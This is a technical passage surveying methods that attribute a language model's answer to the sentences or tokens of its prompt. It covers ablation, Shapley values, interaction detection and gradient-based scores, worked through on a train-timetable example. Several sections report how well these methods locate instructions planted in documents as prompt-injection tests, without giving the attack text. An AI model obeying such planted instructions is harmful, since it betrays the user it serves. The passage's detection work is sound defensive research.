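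Liaw and colleagues avoid computing the table. They draw a random complex number g_i for each source and calculate how the gradient changes in the direction g. Apart from a known factor, this gives the sum of T_ij g_j over j, for every i at the same time. Multiplying by the complex conjugate of g_i and averaging over many random draws isolates the entry they want:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\bar g_i \sum_j T_{ij}\, g_j\Big] = T_{ii}$$

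The other terms average to zero because the random numbers for different sources are independent. The same calculation gives the higher terms and an estimate of how noisy each source's result is. The algorithm then scores the noisiest sources exactly, by ordinary deletion.

For an error proportional to ε, with a fixed probability of success, the number of evaluations is

$$O\!\left(\min\left\{n,\ \frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}\right\}\right)$$

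where n is the number of sources. The proof requires *stability*, which means roughly that the terms of the expansion shrink quickly. For each order, take the squares of all the coefficients across the whole prompt, add them up and take the square root. For the main theorem, this total must stay below a constant divided by 4 for the first-order terms, by 16 for the second-order terms, by 64 for the third, and so on. The allowed error is ε times that constant, so the guarantee is useful only if the constant stays small as prompts grow. A prompt in which thousands of sources each had a large effect, or in which the response depended on intricate combinations of many sources, would need a large constant.

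Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm that can only request values and derivatives of φ can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Their proof uses functions with only second-order terms, for which finding the leave-one-out values amounts to finding the diagonal of an unknown table from a limited number of random-looking summaries. An algorithm that used the network's internal structure could still be faster.

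The number of evaluations doesn't depend on prompt length, but it is large for prompts of ordinary size. With the constants in the proof, an ε of 1/16 and a 1% chance of failure require about 19,500 evaluations, nearly twice as many as scoring 10,000 sentences directly. Each evaluation also takes more compute than a plain forward pass because it computes derivatives. Constants in proofs are often larger than necessary, so the method may need far fewer evaluations in practice, but nobody has shown this on a long prompt.

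Liaw and colleagues ran their only experiment on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using one prompt of 12 short news items and a question that only the seventh item could answer. They scored that item exactly and applied the random method to the other eleven. With eight random draws per trial, the estimates varied less than those from an earlier type of sketch, and the measured terms of the expansion shrank over the first four orders, as stability requires. However, both results exclude the seventh item, the only one that could answer the question. Liaw and colleagues call the experiments "extremely minimal" and note that direct deletion may be faster for 12 items.

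The gradual deletion changes attention, the mechanism through which each token uses information from the tokens before it. A deletion weight of 0.5 halves a token's share of attention before the model rescales the shares to add up to one. No edit to the text could produce this partly deleted prompt. At a weight of 1, the token has no effect on the others, as if it had been deleted, except that later tokens keep their original position numbers. Ordinary deletion moves those tokens up to close the gap, so the two methods can give slightly different scores.

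### Averaging over a token instead of deleting it

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, compare the prompt with one in which a token is *unknown*. Their score for the token x_i in a prompt x is

$$A_i = \log \frac{p(R \mid x)}{\sum_{v} p(R \mid x_{i \to v})\; p(v \mid x_{\neg i})}$$

where v runs over the whole vocabulary, x_{i→v} is the prompt with v in place of x_i, and the last factor is the probability the model gives to v in view of the rest of the prompt. For the "2" in "2 h 40 min", the comparison would mostly be with other plausible journey times, such as 1 h 40 min or 3 h 40 min.

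The method's score can differ sharply from a leave-one-out score. If the rest of the prompt makes the real token 90% probable, the sum in the denominator is at least 0.9 times the numerator, and the method's score can't exceed 0.11, no matter how much removing the token would change the response. The score therefore reflects only information that the rest of the prompt doesn't already supply.

### What access each method needs

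| Method | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Exact leave-one-out | Log-probability of a supplied response under any edited prompt |
| Reusing computation | The same, plus control over the stored keys and values |
| Proxy model alone | The large model's response as text, and log-probabilities from the proxy |
| TracLLM | Log-probabilities of a supplied response, or newly generated text as a substitute |
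| Sketching | The model's weights, its gradients and higher derivatives, and the ability to alter its attention |
| Averaging over a token | The model's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, including at positions inside the prompt |

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can meet all of these requirements. Meeting them is harder with commercial models. Shilpika and colleagues describe log-probabilities as easy to obtain when a model runs locally rather than through a chatbot or a vendor's interface, and Wang and colleagues warn that they may be unavailable for models such as GPT-4o. These are general remarks, and providers change their interfaces, so an analyst should check the current documentation to see whether the provider returns log-probabilities for a response that the *user* supplies.

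Log-probabilities for newly generated tokens aren't enough. Without s2 the model might write "I can't tell", and the interface would report the probability of those words instead of "Mara arrives at 16:50." If the interface lets the user supply the beginning of a reply and lists the most likely next tokens, the analyst can supply "Mara arrives at" and look for "16:50" in the list. This workaround is only partial, because after an important deletion the token may be too improbable to be listed.

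A proxy model avoids the problem because it needs only the text of the response. But Liu and colleagues tested proxies only for open-weight models, and a closed model's family may not include a small open model.

For models that return only text, Wang and colleagues generate a new answer from each edited prompt and measure its word overlap with the original, using a score called BLEU. With three instructions planted in each document, this version of TracLLM found 90% of the planted passages for GPT-4o-mini. It is well suited to attacks, where removing the cause changes the answer completely. It is less sensitive for ordinary answers, because a new answer can match the original word for word and hide a small effect such as that of s1.

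## Removing many combinations of sources

In the train example, deleting s1 and s4 together would show that the departure time matters, which leave-one-out scores miss. But an analyst rarely knows in advance which sentences to delete together, and the number of combinations doubles with every extra source, from 16 for four sentences to about 3 × 10²⁹ for 98. The practical alternative is to measure a sample of the combinations and fit a simple model that predicts the effects of the others.

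### ContextCite, step by step

ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) starts by drawing random subsets of the sources. Each source has an even chance of being kept, so a typical ablation removes about half of the context. The model then computes the probability of the original response given each shortened prompt. This probability is f(v), where v is a list of ones and zeros recording which sources were kept.

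The next step converts the probability to log-odds:

$$g(v) = \log \frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)}$$

Log-odds suit a linear model better than probabilities do, because a sum of source effects can take any value, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. Scores based on log-odds also differ in size from scores based on log-probabilities. When the probability of "16:50" falls from 0.90 to 0.01, its log-probability falls by 4.50 but its log-odds fall by 6.79. For a long response, the two scales nearly coincide because f(v) is so small that 1 − f(v) is almost 1.

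Finally, ContextCite fits a linear *surrogate model*, which predicts the log-odds from the list of sources that stayed in:

$$\hat g(v) = b + w_1 v_1 + \cdots + w_d v_d$$

It chooses b and the weights to minimise

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(g(v_i) - \hat g(v_i)\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} |w_j|$$

where n is the number of ablations. The first part penalises wrong predictions and the second penalises large weights. This kind of regression, called LASSO, sets many weights to exactly zero. The weights are the attribution scores, so w_j estimates how much source j adds to the log-odds of the response.

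The penalty keeps the number of ablations low. For the 98-sentence article on the climate of Antarctica, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used only 32. With 32 measurements and 98 weights, ordinary least squares has infinitely many perfect solutions, but LASSO can still find a good one if only a few sources matter. In theory, the number of ablations it needs grows in proportion to k log d, where k is the number of sources that matter and d is the total. If k stays the same, going from 98 sources to 9,604 only doubles the number of ablations needed.

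Two sentences dominated the Antarctic example. In a plot of the surrogate's predictions against measured log-odds, the points fell into four clusters, one for each way of keeping or removing those two sentences. Removing both had nearly the same effect as the two separate removals added together, which is consistent with a linear model.

One experiment tested how often only a few sources matter, using 1,000 news articles and 1,000 Wikipedia questions and deleting each sentence of the context in turn. Usually only a few deletions changed the probability of a generated statement by a factor of two or more, even in long contexts. This count probably misses some sentences, because deleting one has little effect when another repeats its information. Better evidence is that a surrogate fitted with LASSO on only a few ablations accurately predicted the effects of ablations it had not seen.

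The size of the scores matters as well as their order. When Llama-3-8B named the party of Robert Askin, an Australian politician, the highest score for any sentence in the article was 0.04, compared with 34.3 for a statement in one of the model's news summaries. That sentence would still come first in a ranked list, but a score this low suggests that no single sentence made much difference, perhaps because the article repeats the information or because the model could have answered without the article.

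Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that 32 ablations take 32 times as much compute as generating the response. This seems too high for long responses, because rescoring processes all their tokens in one pass. The passes can also run in parallel and be reused for every statement in a response. Compared with leave-one-out, ContextCite saves more compute on longer prompts. HotpotQA contexts average 42 sentences, so exact leave-one-out scores need about 43 passes and ContextCite saves little. In TyDi QA, where each context is a whole Wikipedia article, the average is 166 sentences and the longest has 872.

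### The 2024 results and their uses

The original comparison is now mainly of historical interest because newer models have replaced the ones it used. Cohen-Wang and colleagues attributed sentences in responses from Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They measured the top-k log-probability drop, which is the effect of deleting the k highest-scored sources. They also measured the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which is how well the sources' summed scores rank random ablations by their effects.

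With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out scores, attention weights, gradients and text similarity, and using more ablations, up to 256, improved it further. Attention came close for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini. A smaller test on Llama-3-70B also favoured ContextCite. No method can beat leave-one-out when k is 1, because leave-one-out tries every single-source deletion and finds the one with the largest effect. The LDS favours ContextCite because ContextCite learns from the same kind of random ablations that the LDS tests.

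The researchers tried three uses of the scores. In the first, they gave Llama-3-8B only the highest-scored sources for one of its own answers and asked whether the answer followed from them. The probability the model assigned to "yes" separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than when it was given the whole context. This held on both HotpotQA and Natural Questions, with 1,000 questions from each and 256 ablations per answer.

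In the second use, described earlier, the model answers again from a shortened context. This improved the average F1 score, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, on both datasets. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that the sources behind a wrong answer can help correct it because the model had sometimes found the right sentences but misread them due to the irrelevant text around them. Shortening the context can fix that, but it can't help if the model relied on the wrong sentences. The researchers plot the gains from both uses but don't give exact figures.

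ContextCite's overall figure of more than 95% for planted instructions combines three sets of attacks with different results. It ranked the planted text first in 90% of 20 handwritten attacks on Phi-3-mini, in 85% of 22 machine-optimised attacks on the same model, and in 90 of 91 attacks on Llama-3-8B. The last set is by far the largest, so it dominates the total. One miss was a planted instruction to mention 10-ball, a form of pool, which changed only a small part of the answer. In another, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article containing an optimised attack, and ContextCite gave the highest score to an ordinary sentence about a protester's death. That ranking was arguably correct, because the model also refused without the attack.

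Later researchers have used ContextCite as a baseline, with mixed results. In the TracLLM tests on long documents with repeated planted instructions, it found fewer of the planted passages than scoring each passage alone, and took far longer. The way different methods divide credit between sources that repeat each other helps explain this.

### Three ways to divide the credit

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the log-odds of "16:50" rise by 6 if the prompt contains s2 and at least one of s1 and s4. Otherwise they don't change.

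Leave-one-out scores start from the full prompt, where the gain is 6. Deleting s2 reduces it to 0, so s2 scores 6. Deleting s1 leaves s2 and s4, which are enough, so s1 scores 0. The same holds for s4, and s3 never matters. The scores are 0, 6, 0 and 0, so the departure time scores no higher than the café chairs.

A linear fit looks at all 16 subsets. Every source is present in half of them and appears equally often with and without each of the others. Without a LASSO penalty, the weight of a source is then just the average gain when it is present minus the average when it is absent. We can ignore s3, which leaves eight subsets of s1, s2 and s4:

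- With s2 present, three of the four subsets give 6, an average of 4.5. Without it the average is 0, so its weight is 4.5.
- With s1 present, two of the four subsets give 6, an average of 3. Without it only one does (s2 with s4), an average of 1.5, so its weight is 1.5.
- By symmetry, s4 also has a weight of 1.5.

*Shapley values* come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to share out what a group earns together. Imagine adding the sources to an empty prompt one at a time, and give each source whatever gain it brings when it arrives. Its Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. Leaving out s3 again, there are six:

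| Order of arrival | Source that completes the answer |
|---|---|
| s1, s2, s4 | s2 |
| s1, s4, s2 | s2 |
| s4, s1, s2 | s2 |
| s4, s2, s1 | s2 |
| s2, s1, s4 | s1 |
| s2, s4, s1 | s4 |

Sentence s2 gets the 6 units in four of the six orders, so its value is 4. The other two sentences get them in one order each, so each has a value of 1.

| Method | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
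| Leave-one-out | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Shapley values | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Linear fit over all subsets | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 7.5 |

Shapley values always add up to the difference between the outcomes for the full and empty prompts, but the linear weights may not, because the fit also has an intercept (here −1.5). The fit predicts the full prompt's outcome correctly (−1.5 + 7.5 = 6), but it predicts a gain of 3 from s2 alone when the true gain is 0. It accounts for 73% of the variation among the 16 outcomes, the most any linear model can.

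The general formula for the Shapley value of source i among N sources is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\;\sum_{\substack{S \not\ni i \\ |S| = k-1}} \frac{v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)}{\binom{N-1}{k-1}}$$

where v(S) is the gain from the subset S. An exact calculation needs the value of every subset, which means about a million passes for 20 sources. The usual way out is to sample orders at random. With 98 sources, each order takes 97 passes besides those for the empty and full prompts, so 100 orders take about 9,700.

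Another estimator, Kernel SHAP, fits a linear model much as ContextCite does but gives the most weight to subsets that are nearly empty or nearly full. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that equal weighting identified more influential sources, especially with few ablations. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) found that Kernel SHAP often predicted the effect of random ablations worse than a constant guess. They don't find this surprising, because Shapley values are meant to divide a total among sources, not to predict the effect of removing half the prompt.

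The linear fit gives smaller weights than Shapley values do to sources that repeat each other. If any one of five copies of an instruction is enough to produce an answer, a copy makes a difference only when the other four are absent. This happens in one subset in 16, so each copy receives a sixteenth of the gain, while its Shapley value would be a fifth. Weights this small can easily be obscured by the effects of other passages or removed by LASSO's penalty, which may partly explain ContextCite's results on repeated attacks.

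### Different draws, different scores

Two people who run ContextCite on the same response can get different scores because they draw different random subsets of the sources. If we drew n random ablations of the train prompt instead of measuring all 16 subsets, the standard error of each weight in the unpenalised fit would be roughly 3/√n. With 32 ablations this is 0.53, so one analyst could easily report 1.0 for s1 and another 2.0, while the source about café chairs might score 0.5. With 256 ablations it falls to 0.19.

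Rare combinations cause a less visible problem. A random ablation removes all five copies of a repeated instruction only once in 32 draws on average. The chance that this never happens in 32 ablations is (31/32)³², or 36%, and in that case the data would contain no sign that the instruction mattered. With 256 ablations, the chance falls to 0.03% for five copies but is still 78% for ten.

Benchmark results average over hundreds of prompts, which evens out this variation, but someone explaining one suspicious answer has only one prompt. Repeating the analysis with a fresh draw of ablations shows how much the scores change, which is worth reporting. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also recommend holding back a few ablations to check the surrogate's predictions. This second check can reveal a poor fit even when the scores are stable. More ablations make the scores more stable, but they don't help a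 linear model describe sources that work only in combination.

### Shapley values without sampling

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids sampling by replacing the language model with a simpler predictor, for which exact Shapley values are quick to compute. The method stores each token in the context with a numerical representation of the text just before it. To explain a token in the response, it finds the stored representations most similar to that of the question and the response so far. Each of these nearest neighbours counts as a vote for the token stored with it.

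A set of context tokens has value 1 if its vote produces the token in the response and 0 otherwise. Only the nearest neighbours can affect the vote, so an algorithm can count the relevant subsets without listing them. The time needed grows with the square of the number of context tokens, or linearly if only one neighbour votes, as in all of Xiao and colleagues' experiments. Adding up token values gives scores for sentences or whole responses.

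The table compares TokenShapley with ContextCite at different numbers of ablations. The first test is to find a value stored under a random key, and the second is to find the passage that human annotators marked as the answer. The third measures how much the log-probability of a news summary falls when the attributed sentences are deleted.

| Test | ContextCite, 8 | ContextCite, 64 | ContextCite, 256 | TokenShapley |
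|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key lookup, accuracy (Llama-3-8B) | 82.8% | 100% | – | 100% |
| Natural Questions, F1 for top five sentences | 0.329 | 0.405 | 0.412 | 0.417 |
| News summaries, log-probability drop (Llama-3-8B) | 0.88 | 1.38 | – | 1.01 |

Most of ContextCite's improvement comes between 8 and 64 ablations. TokenShapley is very slightly ahead at finding the marked passage but does worse than ContextCite with 64 ablations at finding the sentences that influenced a summary. The main improvement Xiao and colleagues report, 11–23%, is over a method based on similarity between internal representations, not over ContextCite.

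This pattern makes sense because the Shapley values are exact for the nearest-neighbour vote but not for the language model. The method finds places where the same token followed similar text, so it works well for copied names and numbers. It would fail in the train example. If "16:50" is a single token, that token appears nowhere in the prompt, so no set of neighbours can vote for it and all four sentences score 0.

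### What one score per source hides

If two sources in a prompt, A and B, together raise the log-odds of an answer by 5, each source might be enough to produce that increase by itself, or the model might need both.

| | Either suffices | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gain with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Gain with A only | 5 | 0 |
| Gain with B only | 5 | 0 |
| Gain with both | 5 | 5 |
| Leave-one-out scores | 0 and 0 | 5 and 5 |
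| Shapley values | 2.5 and 2.5 | 2.5 and 2.5 |
| Linear weights | 2.5 and 2.5 | 2.5 and 2.5 |

Leave-one-out scores compare the full prompt with the prompt missing one source. Removing A leaves the gain at 5 if either source suffices, and reduces it to 0 if both are needed. Shapley values average each source's contribution over the two orders in which the sources can be added. The first source added contributes all 5 units if either suffices, and the second does if both are needed. Each source is first in one order and second in the other, so it averages 2.5 in both cases. The linear weight of A is the average gain with A minus the average gain without it, which is 5 − 2.5 in the first case and 2.5 − 0 in the second. Only the intercept of the linear model differs (1.25 and −1.25), and attribution tools don't normally report it as a score.

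Deleting A removes a false claim from the answer if the model needs both sources, but not if either one suffices. Leave-one-out scores distinguish these cases, but they make both sources look irrelevant when either suffices. It helps to compute Shapley values as well. In the train example, s2 has a leave-one-out score of 6 and a Shapley value of 4, which suggests that it depends on other sources. For s1, the leave-one-out score is 0 and the Shapley value is 1, which suggests that another source can replace it.

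### Scoring combinations directly

An *interaction score* measures what a combination adds beyond the effects of its parts. For two sources it is

$$I(A,B) = v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

This gives 5 − 5 − 5 + 0 = −5 when either source suffices and 5 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 5 when both are needed. A negative score means the sources overlap, and a positive one means they work together.

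In the train example, let x₁ be 1 if s1 is present and 0 if not, and likewise for the others. The gain is then exactly

$$6x_1x_2 + 6x_2x_4 - 6x_1x_2x_4$$

The first two terms represent the gain from combining the journey time with either departure sentence. The third corrects for counting that gain twice when both departure sentences are present. The scores derived earlier can also be computed from this formula. Splitting each term equally among its sources gives the Shapley values, so s1 gets 6/2 − 6/3 = 1. Dividing each pair's term by 2 and the three-way term by 4 gives the linear weights, so s1 gets 3 − 1.5 = 1.5.

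Such terms are hard to find in a long prompt because a hundred sources form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, avoids testing every combination by assuming that only a few have a large effect. It describes the model's output as a sum of Fourier terms, one for each combination. A term changes sign whenever one of the sources in its combination is added to or removed from the prompt. This form is less sensitive to noise than the formula above, and converting between the two is straightforward.

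SPEX removes sources in planned patterns that add the Fourier terms together in groups. If only a few terms are large, many groups contain only one large term. The algorithm then repeats the measurements with selected sources switched in or out. Each switch reverses the sign of some terms, depending on which sources they include, so the sequence of signs identifies the combination of sources in a large term. An error-correcting code, like those that protect digital messages, lets the algorithm read the sequence despite interference from small terms.

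Kang and colleagues tested how well different surrogates predicted the effect of random ablations on Llama-3.2-3B's answers to HotpotQA questions. The table shows R², where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

| Sentences in the prompt | Linear fit | All combinations up to the largest feasible size | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
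| 16–31 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 32–63 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 64–127 | 0.53 | – | 0.63 |

Interactions clearly matter here, as expected for questions that require combining facts. Listing the combinations works about as well as SPEX when the prompt is short enough to make it feasible, so the main advantage of SPEX is that it can handle longer prompts. On those prompts, SPEX still leaves more than a third of the variation unexplained.

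One SPEX case study shows what interactions can add to scores for single words. It changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading *away* from the five people on the track and there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini still gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. Scores for single words attributed the error mainly to the two uses of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful four-way interaction between those two words, "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the problem.

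Llama-3.2-3B also usually failed. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the final sentence, a remark about not having stretched, and removing that sentence raised accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%. This helps confirm the scores, although the model still answered wrongly about four times in five.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of model calls by using the fact that when a large combination matters, the smaller combinations inside it usually matter too. The train example follows this pattern in Fourier form, where the three-way term for s1, s2 and s4 comes with a term for each pair of them and each sentence alone. They measured the pattern on 20 samples from a sentiment classifier and a model that matches images to captions. For the most important combinations, more than 80% of the subsets made by leaving out one member were also important. Neither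 model generates text, so this is only indirect evidence about language models that write answers.

ProxySPEX measures random ablations, as ContextCite does, but fits *gradient boosted trees* instead of a linear model. These are series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of those before it. A tree that splits first on whether s2 is present and then on whether s1 is present represents their interaction. The algorithm extracts the Fourier terms from the trees and keeps the largest. About 200 terms were enough in two of the tests.

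On the two models that don't generate text, ProxySPEX matched SPEX with about a tenth of the calls. Butler and colleagues also tested ProxySPEX on Llama models of 8 billion parameters, with HotpotQA prompts of 64–128 sentences and reading-comprehension passages of 256–512 words. Across all four datasets, its predictions were roughly 15–25% better than those of LASSO. ProxySPEX kept improving with more ablations after LASSO had stopped, as we should expect if LASSO is limited by its linear form rather than by a shortage of data.

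| Method | Model evaluations for 100 sources |
|---|---|
| ContextCite | 32–256 |
| Exact leave-one-out | 101 |
| ProxySPEX | About 1,300–5,300 |
| SPEX, standard setting | About 31,500 |

The researchers used these figures in their experiments or calculated them from their formulas, but these are not the minimum needed for a given accuracy. ProxySPEX works less well when a large combination matters but its parts do not, because the trees then have no effects from smaller combinations to build on. Both groups of researchers warn that long lists of interactions are hard to interpret.

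For a single answer, an approach that needs less compute is to pick six suspect sources and measure all 64 combinations of them, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. This gives exact interaction scores for those six. The six should include passages that repeat one another, even if they score low. Otherwise, the analysis could leave out s1 and s4 for the same reason that leave-one-out scores missed them.

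## Reading influence from gradients and attention

Most of the methods so far change the prompt and run the model again, often dozens or hundreds of times. Anyone with access to the model's weights can also use *gradients*, which measure how sensitive the output is to each input token, and *attention weights*, which measure how much each token drew on the tokens before it. A single run can supply either one for the whole prompt. But neither directly measures the effect of removing a source, so their value as attribution scores depends on how well they predict that effect.

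### A small change and a deletion

A language model first turns each token into an *embedding*, a vector of up to several thousand numbers. The gradient of the log-probability of "16:50" with respect to the embedding of "40" measures how fast the log-probability changes as each of those numbers changes. One backward pass computes these rates for every token. To get one score per token, analysts often take the length of its vector of rates. A length is never negative, so this score can't distinguish a token that supports the answer from one that counts against it.

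Deleting a token isn't a small change. Suppose we fade out s2, the sentence giving the journey time, by multiplying its embeddings by a number that falls from 1 to 0. The invented figures below assume that the model can still read the sentence until the number falls to about 0.5, and that multiplying by 0 has the same effect as deleting the sentence.

| Share of s2's embeddings left | Probability of "16:50" | Log-probability |
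|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| 0.6 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | −3.91 |
| 0.0 | 0.01 | −4.61 |

The slope is almost zero at the real prompt, so s2 gets a gradient score near zero even though removing it causes a drop of 4.50. A gradient score can also be too high, when the slope is steep at the real prompt but levels off almost immediately.

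Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, give the minimal example of the function max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2), which has the same form as a common building block of neural networks. At x₁ = x₂ = 0, its value and both gradients are 0. Raising x₁ to 2.1 increases the value to 0.1, so x₁ matters, but no measurement at the starting point would reveal this.

### Integrated gradients

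Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, uses every row of the fading table instead of only the first. Nguyen writes the score of input number i as

$$A_i = (x_i - x_{0,i}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x_0 + \alpha (x - x_0)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here f is the model score to be explained, x is the real input and x₀ is the *baseline*, usually an embedding of zeros for every token. The formula averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the real input, then multiplies it by the difference between the two. This gives a value for each number in a token's embedding, and the token's score is the sum of those values.

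The scores then satisfy the *completeness* identity:

$$\sum_i A_i = f(x) - f(x_0)$$

This holds because, at each point on the line, the gradients multiplied by the distances add up to f's rate of change along the line. Adding up those rates gives the total change. If we fade only s2, s2 receives the full 4.50.

When all the sentences fade together, the total gain is divided among them. The simplified train example gave a gain of 6x₁x₂ + 6x₂x₄ − 6x₁x₂x₄, where each x was 1 or 0. If we instead let each x be the share of a sentence that remains, and set them all to α, the slope for s1 is 6α − 6α², which averages 1 over the path. For s2 it is 12α − 6α², which averages 4. These averages equal the Shapley values from before. Partly faded embeddings correspond to no real text, so a transformer may not respond to them this simply, and we shouldn't expect the match to carry over.

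The choice of baseline also matters. Pramanik and colleagues return to their function with a baseline of x₁ = x₂ = −1 and a real input of x₁ = x₂ = 0. Every gradient on the line between them is zero, so integrated gradients gives both inputs a score of zero. The researchers count this as a failure, but it is better taken as a warning about baselines. The function is zero at both ends of the line, so there is no change to divide up and the scores are complete. The influence of x₁ appears only in a comparison with an input such as 2.1, which is not on the line.

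In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over n steps, each of which takes a forward and a backward pass. Completeness provides a check on this approximation, because the gap between the summed scores and the actual change, called the *residual*, should shrink as n grows.

### When the path crosses between experts

Nguyen found that this check can fail badly on OLMoE-1B-7B, the model used earlier to measure the generated prefix's share of the scores. OLMoE has mixture-of-experts layers, in which a router scores a set of sub-networks (the experts) for each token and sends the token through the few that score highest. The layer combines their outputs using weights that change smoothly with the input, but the selection of experts changes abruptly.

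An abrupt change in the output doesn't contribute to any gradient. Suppose the output rises at a steady rate of 1 along the path, but also jumps by 1 halfway, when the model switches to a different expert. The total change is 2, but the gradient is 1 wherever it exists, so the scores add up to 1 no matter how many steps we take.

Nguyen tested whether routing was responsible by running integrated gradients on 60 questions in two ways. In the first, the router chose the experts again at every step. In the second, every step reused the experts chosen for the real input, and only the combining weights could vary. The table gives the median residual as a percentage of the change in the model's score.

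| Steps | Routing recomputed | Routing frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 56% | – |
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

The typical residual at 50 steps with recomputed routing was larger than the change the scores were supposed to explain. Freezing the routing lowered the residual on all 60 questions at 50 steps and on 57 at 200 steps. The code recovered the exact scores for a linear model, so a programming error is unlikely. Pilot runs on two other mixture-of-experts models, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Mixtral-8x7B, also gave large, erratic residuals that changed substantially with frozen routing.

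A single jump would leave a steady residual, but this one more than doubles and then falls again. It probably swings because the path crosses many changes of expert, and a limited number of steps can hit or miss the steep stretches between them.

Freezing the routing also changes the baseline to a blank input processed by the experts chosen for the real prompt, which wouldn't occur in normal use. Anyone publishing integrated gradients scores for a mixture-of-experts model should therefore state how they handled routing and how large the residual was. If the residual is large, the scores aren't shares of the total change, although their ranking may still be useful.

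### Choosing what the gradient explains

A gradient method has to differentiate a single number, and that number needn't be the score of the generated token. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, compare three choices. (This is a different Liu from the first author of *AttriBoT*.) Let y be the last vector the model computes before it produces the logits, and let J_t be the matrix of derivatives of y with respect to the embedding of token t. The score of the token is

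$$\text{Influence}_t = \lVert v^{\top} J_t \rVert_2$$

where v is a direction in which y could move. The score is the furthest that a small change of fixed size in the token's embedding could push y in that direction.

- In *Semantic Scope*, v is the vector that the model uses to compute the logit of one chosen token. The score is then the length of that logit's gradient.
- In *Fisher Scope*, v is the direction in which a small movement of y changes the whole distribution over next tokens the most.
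- In *Temperature Scope*, v points along y itself. Lengthening y without turning it multiplies every logit by the same factor and makes the distribution more sharply peaked, so the score reflects a token's effect on the model's confidence.

Fisher Scope solves a technical problem. The usual measure of how far one distribution has moved from another is the KL divergence. It is zero when nothing has changed and can't go lower, so its gradient at the real input is always zero. The change appears only in the second derivatives, which normally take much more computation. But with respect to y, they have a simple formula:

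$$F = W^{\top}\big(\operatorname{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\top}\big)W$$

where W is the matrix that turns y into logits and p is the list of next-token probabilities. Fisher Scope takes v from this matrix, so one backward pass through the network is still enough.

Liu and colleagues tested the three scopes on six models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. They used 1,000 English passages from LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word, and 1,000 German-to-English translations. For each, they replaced the highest-scored 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and combined the drops in the correct word's log-probability into one figure. On LAMBADA with Llama-3.2 1B, this figure was 1.32 for Fisher Scope, 1.28 for the gradient multiplied by the embedding, 1.19 for integrated gradients and 0.26 for random tokens.

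The best scope significantly beat the best older method in ten of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. This comparison slightly favours the scopes, because the researchers picked the best method on each side from the same results and had three scopes to pick from but only two older gradient methods. Most margins were also small compared with the gap between any gradient method and random choice. Integrated gradients won clearly in one case, translation with Gemma-3 4B, but this lead disappeared when the researchers inserted padding tokens instead of zeros.

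Fisher and Temperature Scope usually did at least as well as methods aimed at the correct word, although neither uses that word. The suggested explanation is that the tokens that shift the whole distribution are also the ones its likely words depend on. If so, these scopes would be useful when there is no single right continuation. But they still measure small changes, so they would miss s2 in the fading example, as an ordinary gradient would.

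### Tracing answers back to documents

Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, combine an ablation with gradients in a method called MIRAGE. It first finds the tokens in an answer that depend on the retrieved documents. For each token, the model computes the next-token distribution with and without the documents, keeping the question and the generated prefix the same. MIRAGE selects a token if the KL divergence between the two distributions is high, for instance more than one standard deviation above the average for that answer. In "Mara arrives at 16:50", we expect it to select only the time.

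To trace a selected token y_i, MIRAGE finds the token y_i* that the model would have written there without the documents. Each document token c_j then gets the score

$$a_j = \big\lVert \nabla_{c_j}\big(p(y_i) - p(y_i^*)\big)\big\rVert_2$$

with both probabilities computed from the full prompt. This is the contrastive approach of Yin and Neubig with an automatically chosen foil. It avoids the search for a suitable foil, but if the model would have written the same token anyway, the two probabilities are equal and the formula gives every document a score of zero. The method cites whichever documents contain the highest-scored tokens, such as the top 5%.

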